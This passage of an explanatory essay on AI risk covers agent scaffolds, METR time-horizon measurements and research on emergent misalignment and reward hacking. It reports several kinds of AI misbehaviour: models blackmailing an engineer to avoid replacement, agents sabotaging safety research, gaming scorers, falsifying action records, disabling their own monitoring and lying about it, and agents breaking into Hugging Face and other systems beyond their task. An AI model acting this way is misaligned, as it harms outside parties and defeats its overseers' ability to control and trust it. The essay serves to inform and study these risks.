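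DeepSeek followed OpenAI's o1 with a comparable reasoning model in only four months, which supports Alexander's point about speed. Many earlier criticisms, including LeCun's slide, applied to models that only imitated text, and companies fixed part of the problem by changing how they trained them. Whether people call the result a language model or a new paradigm makes little difference to the risk.

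### Danger short of general intelligence

A system can be dangerous without matching people at everything. A model that can break into computers is a threat even if it can't load a dishwasher, so LeCun's exception for mathematics and software covers some of the abilities that worry people most. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun himself is not worried. He blames this year's incidents with runaway agents on badly designed containment and thinks current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity.

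Unreliability gives less protection when an attacker can fail and try again. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a 500-step attack succeeds only 0.7% of the time. But if the attacker can run it 500 times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 96%. An AI system trying to escape human control would probably have fewer chances, because one clumsy attempt could alert the people in charge. It would also need people or robots to keep its power stations and chip factories running, so AI's lack of physical skill is a bigger obstacle to a lasting takeover than to a cyberattack.

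## How did text generators become agents?

The third premise of the case for danger is that people can turn the models into agents, which act for long periods with little supervision. A language model by itself can only output text. It becomes an agent when a fairly simple program carries out some of that text as commands.

### The loop

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a coding agent to find out why discounted orders come out too expensive. The program around the model, which developers call a scaffold, sends the model this request and a list of the commands it may use, such as opening or changing a file and running a program. The model continues the text, as always, this time with a command to run the shop's automatic tests. The scaffold recognises the command, runs the tests and adds the result to the text: a $100 item with a $10 discount should come to $90, but the shop charged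 $110.

The scaffold then runs the model again on the whole text, including the test result. The model outputs a command to open the file that calculates totals. The scaffold adds the file's contents, which include the line `total = price + discount`. The model outputs a version of the line with a minus sign, and the scaffold writes it into the file. The model then outputs a command to rerun the tests, which all pass. Finally, the model writes a sentence explaining the repair. Because the sentence contains no command, the scaffold shows it to the owner and stops.

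A programmer can write a basic scaffold in a few dozen lines. It doesn't change the model's weights, and the model has access to earlier steps only because they are in its input. On a long job, the text becomes too long for the model's input, so the scaffold has to cut or summarise it, and the agent may then repeat something that has already failed. The scaffold also determines what the agent can affect. The same loop could refund customers or delete the shop's records if the owner added commands for doing so.

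### From AutoGPT to trained agents

AutoGPT, the free program that worried Bengio in 2023, put a loop like this around GPT-4. People gave it goals such as researching a market and starting a business, and it divided each goal into subtasks. It often repeated the same web search or kept adding subtasks without finishing any, while OpenAI charged the user for every round.

GPT-4 had learned from finished documents and from people's ratings of single answers, which gave it little practice at recognising when its last three commands had achieved nothing. Running a model in a loop also feeds its own mistakes back to it, and Sinha and colleagues later found that models without reasoning training make more errors when their input already contains errors.

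Developers have since extended reinforcement learning from single answers to whole tasks. They collect software projects with a known bug and tests that detect it, and let the agent work on each project until it stops. If it attempts a repair sixteen times and the tests pass in four, training makes the commands in those four attempts more likely. These may include steps that finished documents rarely show, such as undoing a change that made things worse. A single reward at the end gives little information about which of a hundred commands helped, so the method needs many attempts, but a program can grade them all. The method also rewards an agent that passes the tests by cheating, which is one source of agents' misconduct.

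### Measuring agents by human time

The best-known measure of progress in agents is the "50% time horizon", the length of task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

METR begins by timing people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years of experience on average to do tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, all of which a program can mark. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results:

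ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person *t* minutes, and *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At the horizon *p* is 50%, which makes the left side zero, so the horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*) minutes. For an invented agent with *a* = 4.14 and *b* = 0.6, that is about two hours, and the curve gives these predictions:

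| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The same agent would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 24 minutes, so its time horizon is much shorter when the work must be reliable.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. The people METR times start each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would often need less time.

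### From seconds to a working week

In the table below, the figure for GPT-2 comes from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The figures for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the last figure comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information.

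| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
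| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | – |

GPT-4's time horizon of a few minutes largely explains AutoGPT's failures, since users were giving it jobs that would take a person days or weeks.

Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. In the January revision, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Some of this apparent acceleration came from METR expanding its test set from 170 tasks to 228. The change raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which made growth between those models look faster.

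By May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. Once an agent solves most of the longest tasks, its success curve crosses 50% at a task length beyond nearly all the data, and a few results can move that point by many hours. That is why the margin of error for Opus 4.6 runs from less than a day's work to more than a week's.

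In November, METR published a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. If that continued, a horizon of 40 hours would reach 400 hours, or ten working weeks, a year later.

A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, had already estimated the growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of the companies' computing power. The reasoning is sensible, since a company can raise a small budget tenfold much more easily than a large one, but the November figure doesn't show a slowdown yet.

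### How solid is the trend?

METR fits its curve by assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and estimated how difficulty rises with length from the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. They found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

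The correction mostly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of GPT-4's generation. For the strongest models the two methods give nearly the same results, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They are more doubtful about extending the method to the longer tasks on which the working-week figure depends, because there is no reason to expect the steady relationship between human time and difficulty to continue past a day.

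The human times are another weak point. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, and that taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The slope could change if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, and its published data don't show whether it did.

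I would not want to lean on the exact number of hours, then, but the growth is hard to explain away.

The horizon doesn't show how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at a given task, which matters more for judging danger. On tasks near GPT-5's own horizon, METR found that the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models. In 83% of cases, every attempt by one model at one task ended the same way, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. An attacker therefore gains less from repeated attempts than a calculation assuming independence would suggest, because the agent fails some tasks every time.

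### Tests closer to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic marking, and few jobs are like that. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running a test on it. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months*, project maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed a popular benchmark's tests, either for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions.

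Epoch AI tested the models on its own office work, including graphic design and planning research, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Every task still counted as a failure, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented the blanks as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's charts but produced one that was too cluttered to read easily.

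The average understates progress in one respect, because Epoch removes tasks that the models have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to get it right on the first try most of the time, and now partly automates that work. In a follow-up with six models, among them the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met the standard for employees, as Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

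The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses real freelance projects to measure how often an agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. According to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, the index has 240 projects in 23 fields, and 45.6% of the early failures were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. The rise to 41.3% is strong evidence that agents are improving at work that no simple program can grade, though they still fail most of the projects.

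In its November update, METR also tested judgement directly by having models design new tests of AI systems, which is METR's own line of work. Its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

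The widest gap appears in OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal use of AI, which *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. For September, the extrapolation gave the leading models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes. When Naam compared the same models, the ratio fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

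Naam's long horizons are converted from Epoch AI's capability index, not measured on METR's tasks. An 80% threshold is also hard to meet on messy work. If 15% of the tasks that employees hand over are impossible for anyone, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. But OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. A company clearly can't leave an agent to work alone for a week just because it has a week-long horizon on METR's tasks.

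### Do tools have to become agents?

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would push companies towards agents and away from AI systems that only give advice. A person has to read the advice and act on it, which limits how fast the work goes. If a software repair takes 200 commands and someone spends 15 seconds approving each, the approvals alone take 50 minutes. A competitor who lets the agent run without these approvals finishes sooner and can run hundreds of agents at once.

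Branwen also argued that acting makes a system more capable, because the system can choose which document to read or which experiment to run next. Coding agents support this argument, since they can run tests to check whether a repair worked, which a model that only gives advice can't do.

The history of the products since 2022 fits this argument well. But the pressure is weaker where mistakes are expensive, and results like Epoch's give employers a reason to keep checking the work. Users can also limit what an agent can do, for example by letting it edit files but not send payments.

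Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, described an alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to consist of many separate services, each with a limited task and limited resources. One service might design a bridge, another check its strength and a third estimate its cost, while people chose among the results. Each service could be far better at its task than any engineer without having goals beyond the job, so highly capable AI would not have to be a single machine with its own plans.

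Today's agents partly match this picture, since most do one job and then stop. But a single general model can do the designing, checking and costing, where Drexler expected specialised systems. Products such as OpenAI's Dots also keep running between jobs. And if one agent assigns work to others and combines their results, the group can pursue a long-term goal even though each agent has only a short task.

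Bengio wants to design AI systems that lack agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One would produce theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Training would reward the system for accurate explanations, but not for pleasing people or bringing about results in the world. It would treat a sentence in its data as evidence that someone wrote it, without assuming the sentence is true.

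Such a system could help researchers directly or supervise agents. Before an agent carried out a command, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and a program would block the command if the estimate exceeded a set limit. Companies would keep some of the economic benefit of agents, so this is more realistic than asking them to give agents up. It would work only if the estimates were reliable for actions unlike any in the training data.

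A system that answers questions well is already most of an agent. Someone could ask it which action would be most likely to achieve a goal, take that action, report the result and ask again. AutoGPT did this with GPT-4, and failed mainly because GPT-4's answers were not good enough. Bengio's design might prevent a system from developing aims of its own, but people would still have to refrain from putting it in such a loop. Anyone who can download an open-weight model can decide for themselves whether to do that, regardless of what the leading companies agree.

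## Do the models pursue aims that nobody gave them?

The fourth premise of the case for danger is that some agents will pursue aims nobody intended. This is the premise LeCun rejects. When ChatGPT appeared, the argument for it was almost entirely theoretical. Researchers have since run experiments, and in 2026 agents broke into the computer systems of outside organisations while working on tasks that did not call for it.

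### Why different goals favour the same steps

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. He argued that, like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off. It would also try to break into other computers, because more computing power would improve its game. Nobody would have to program it to do either. Bostrom later named this pattern instrumental convergence.

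Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing its task if nobody interferes, but there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Disabling the off switch raises that to 90%. The gain is the same whether the task is curing a disease or making paperclips.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple case, an agent can either accept shutdown or stay on and choose among three other outcomes. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best one for the agent's goal, staying on is the better choice three times out of four. With 99 other outcomes, it is better 99 times out of 100.

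The proof concerns an agent that acts perfectly on a randomly chosen goal, but training doesn't choose goals at random and no trained model acts perfectly. An agent that ranked obeying a shutdown order above finishing its task would gain nothing by disabling its off switch. So the theory explains why self-preservation and extra resources tend to be useful, but it can't predict how often a real model will seek them.

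### A text predictor as an actor

The theory also assumes that the system has a goal, and a freshly pretrained model has no obvious one. In *Simulators* (2022), an influential online essay, the pseudonymous writer janus compared such a model to the laws of physics, which determine how a thrown ball moves but have no goal for where it lands. A model that predicts text can continue a villain's speech as readily as a nurse's, and on this view any goals belong to those characters rather than to the model.

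Murray Shanahan and colleagues made a similar case in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), using the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object at the start and answers questions about it. A chatbot can say it has picked an object without having settled on one. If the user gives up, the chatbot names an object, but if the user regenerates the reply, it may name a different one that also fits all its earlier answers.

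This view would explain Sydney's threats, since the Bing chatbot could play a threatened computer as easily as a polite assistant. Post-training is supposed to keep a model in the assistant's role. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises the idea that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

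Shanahan and colleagues did not find this very comforting. A program that plays a character fighting for its survival can do as much damage as a person in the same position, if it can send emails and spend money.

### What reinforcement learning might change

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so it may produce something closer to a goal. But the result that earns the reward is not always the one the designers intended. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle through the same few targets and never finished the race, a behavior researchers call reward hacking.

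An agent trained to repair software could learn to repair it properly, to do whatever makes the tests pass, or to do whatever earns a high score. As long as the tests are good, all three produce the same behaviour, so the developer can't tell from the scores which one the agent has learned. The behaviour differs when a test is faulty or when the agent gets a chance to alter the test.

Long tasks also give the model practice at setting intermediate goals. A coding agent often installs software that nobody told it to install, because doing so makes the job easier. Setting such goals is useful, and it is also the mechanism that Omohundro and Bostrom described. It doesn't show that the model wants rewards or anything else. Training strengthens whatever computation led to the high score, which might be a general strategy or a collection of habits that work only in familiar settings.

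### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model can also learn far more from its training than its developers intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and in some of them it recommended that AI enslave humanity. It gave malicious answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The same training had no such effect when the requests explained that the insecure code was for a security class. The model had apparently learned from what the code implied about the kind of character who would write it.

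Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained models on bad advice about health, law, money and other subjects. One model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers produced the effect too, although the models received only scores and had no examples of bad behaviour to copy. In their written reasoning, some of these models described themselves as playing a "bad boy" or a similar character.

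Wang and colleagues then searched 2.1 million features inside GPT-4o for the ones that changed most after the training. One of these, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, had an especially strong effect. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the retrained models give fewer. Training on 200 good examples was enough to remove the malicious answers from a model trained on insecure code.

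Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran a related experiment on one medium-sized model. Blocking a set of internal signals that existed before the harmful training reduced malicious answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size changed nothing. Adding those signals to a model that had never received the training raised its rate of malicious answers to as much as 45.4%. However, the blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the treatment may interfere with too much to be useful.

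These experiments support the view that a model is like an actor playing a character. The bad training seems to switch the model to a character it had already learned in pretraining, which helps explain why a little good training can switch it back. The experiments also show that developers could switch a model to the wrong character by accident.

Developers don't deliberately train commercial models on insecure code, but they sometimes reward cheating without noticing. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested the effects of this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where cheating would work. The model learned to cheat, and around the same time it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they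 asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to hide bad intentions behind good behaviour.

Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable removed most of the wider misconduct, although the model still cheated. If cheating is allowed, it implies nothing bad about the character who does it. This finding matches Betley's result with the security class.

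Golechha, Black and Bloom later reported some of the same effect outside a company's production training, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In a milder result, Wang and colleagues found that a model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Cheating therefore seems to spread to other misconduct, but how far it spreads depends on the details of the training.

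### The blackmail experiments

The most famous experiment put models in charge of a fictional company's email. The messages showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model could then accept its replacement or threaten to expose the engineer. In June 2025 Anthropic reported results for 16 leading models. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. In a more extreme version, most of the models cancelled an emergency alert and left a fictional executive to die.

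Anthropic said it had removed the other options to make the models choose between failure and harm. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often an office assistant would blackmail someone. But they do show that the models' safety training failed in a situation where it should have worked, and that this happened to models from companies with different methods.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* later concluded that the behaviour came mostly from pretraining, and that post-training had failed to remove it because nearly all the safety examples were conversations without tool use. Training a model to behave well in very similar scenarios reduced its misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about why the good choice was right, the rate fell to 3%. Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples in which a user faces a dilemma and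 the model gives careful advice.

Since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, no Claude model has resorted to blackmail in this test. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks cannot yet rule out a model that would take catastrophic action on its own. Still, a tendency that developers can remove in a few months seems less inevitable in intelligent systems than the theory might suggest.

### The comparison with talking apes

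Some scientists think that experiments of this kind show very little. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, compare them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe caused excitement by signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded everything that his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs begging for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

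Summerfield and colleagues see the same mistakes in research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They object that this research relies on striking anecdotes. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and falsely told him it was blind, but a researcher had suggested the website and operated the browser. They also find that many studies lack a proper comparison. In one study of cheating at chess, researchers counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, though they could have been bad moves.

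Some critics suspect that much of the alarm comes from the story around the experiment. A model that receives conflicting instructions about whether to shut down will sometimes follow one and sometimes the other. The same behavior would not seem threatening if the instructions concerned which of two desserts to recommend. These critics also argue that a model can play many parts, so judging it by its conduct in one fictional scene is like judging an actor's character by his role as a gangster.

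Researchers who design such scenarios accept much of this, particularly that estimating how often something happens requires comparisons. But they reply that one clear counterexample is enough to refute a developer's claim that a model always follows its rules. On the actor analogy, they point out that users nearly always deal with the same character, the Assistant. If the Assistant behaves as though it has goals, it makes sense to describe it that way, whatever is true of the network that plays it.

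Another weakness of the actor comparison is that an actor playing a gangster knows the gun is a prop, while an AI agent may have no reliable way to tell a staged scenario from a real task. If the agent is connected to real email, it sends real messages. Summerfield and colleagues are right that the blackmail percentages can't serve as forecasts, but they also say they don't consider scheming impossible, or even unlikely in future models.

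### Ten failures that AI researchers reduced

If developers can measure a bad tendency in a model, they may now be able to have AI do much of the work of correcting it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), power seeking and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small open-weight model with it for about half an hour, received the scores and tried again.

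A method's score was the share of the gap between the original model's behaviour and perfect behaviour that it closed, averaged across three to five tests using a geometric mean. A method that closed 40% of the gap on one test and 10% on another would score √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%. If it achieved nothing on one test, its score would be zero, so an agent couldn't do well by improving the result of only one test. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

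The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. The gains carried over to a test the agents never saw and to models up to 4.7 times as large. But the improvements often fell far short of fixing the failure. For example, two runs on sycophancy closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score. The result is still notable for a system that costs about $4 an hour.

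The agents also cheated in 39 of their 1,601 methods (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. A few agents disguised a forbidden plan so that the automated reviewer would approve it. The monitors caught these cases, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 of them, the unfinished model reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive later reinforcement learning on other tasks. The approach also requires a test for the failure, so an agent can't use it on failures that nobody has thought to measure.

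### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and most of the agents ran on a model it did not plan to release. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

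Most of what outsiders know about the agents' reasons comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer for their test worked, so that they could fool it. Early press reports said that the agents wanted the test's answers, but they had already found a general way to produce the answers within hours, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026). They had also read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would reject answers they had not earned.

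They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version did not check how an agent found its answer, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

The agents divided up the work and sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Some gave up their own attempts so that they could gather information for the others. Some experimented with falsifying the records of their actions, and in more than 7% of the transcripts the record did not match what the agent had done. The investigators found that the agents were trying to deceive the scorer and rarely tried to deceive people.

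The agents' behavior varied. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems, and paused. When another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, it continued as if it had permission. Others left, including one that gave its reason as "clearly unethical. We won't."

The known damage was limited. Hugging Face said in a statement that the intruder had reached several credentials and a few internal datasets (quoted in Stokel-Walker, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The company found no sign of changes to its public models. Agents also entered accounts on four other public services (eSecurity Planet, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, 2026) and gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

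OpenAI attributes the incident partly to training. While the company was training the model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings and sent each other forbidden messages, and training rewarded some of this. Impossible tasks made matters worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed.

The company also admits to failures. Staff had noticed forbidden messages and internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related breakdown in July did not understand the significance of these signs. OpenAI's monitoring system, which it had not applied to this test, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. The tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT. OpenAI paused some training to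 improve security, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

The outside investigation was limited to six days on OpenAI's premises and did not cover the company's safeguards or the full extent of the damage. The commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's technical report for including almost none of the models' reasoning, and the company for treating the problem as more ordinary than it is.

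### Other incidents of 2026

In June, before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face, one of them breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay may be more worrying than those effects, since the government couldn't protect people from a breach it didn't know about.

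By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misconduct by its agents, most from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). Later that month it described two more recent cases (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). In both, agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

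Other companies' agents have misbehaved too. Anthropic has reported agents that escaped test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic examined several incidents involving its own models and could not find a single root cause. Its pre-release checks had shown no sign of misconduct this serious.

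In July, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. The model also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The institute then replayed the situation to find out why the model had attacked, and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model might have assumed that the target was part of the exercise, so the researchers told it that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. It attacked just as often. When they asked it separately about such an attack, it often said that it would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked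 more often that they were being tested, which makes their better conduct harder to interpret.

In the replay, the researchers varied one condition at a time and compared the rates, which addresses part of the ape-language criticism. The replay also makes a simple misunderstanding a less likely explanation, although the model may not have treated what the researchers told it as true.

### Did the agents only do as they were told?

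OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Cameron's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026). It later described the events as a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the agent had not "gone rogue" but had cheated to do what OpenAI asked.

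LeCun agreed in an interview with Fortune in October. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He blamed poor containment and called the incidents "totally preventable".

LeCun's criticism of the containment is well supported. Stephen Casper of Harvard also thought OpenAI had isolated and monitored the agents poorly, and OpenAI's own account largely confirms this. But "exactly what they've been asked" is an overstatement. OpenAI asked the agents to solve problems inside a test, and several wrote in their reasoning that attacking another company was probably outside their instructions. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. He was willing to call the agent rogue in the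 sense that it went far beyond what OpenAI intended, without assuming it had malicious goals.

Even if LeCun's description were entirely right, it would not refute the old fear, which doesn't require machines to rebel. Bostrom's paperclip machine does what its makers asked, and Omohundro's chess robot breaks into other computers only to play better chess. Both treat other people's property and instructions as obstacles to their task. The agents at Hugging Face behaved in much the same way to get a test score.

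Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, goes considerably further in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She writes that the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within six months agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She thinks they could then recruit newer models and gradually gain control of the company's research.

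"Halfway" is an impression rather than a measurement, and most of the difficulty is in the remaining half. The agents got in each other's way, quarrelled over tactics and made little effort to hide from people. A lasting takeover would require them to stay hidden from staff who were looking for them and to keep a common purpose for months. But Cotra points out that the agents' techniques for fooling a scorer would also affect records that people read. The evidence might therefore be less complete next time.

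One reader of her post suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to finish its task, and communication and concealment helped it do so. This is probably the best short description of what happened. It is also close to a definition of instrumental convergence, so it gives us reason to doubt that the machine had secret plans, but no reason to think the danger is smaller.

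### Persistence or a settled aim?

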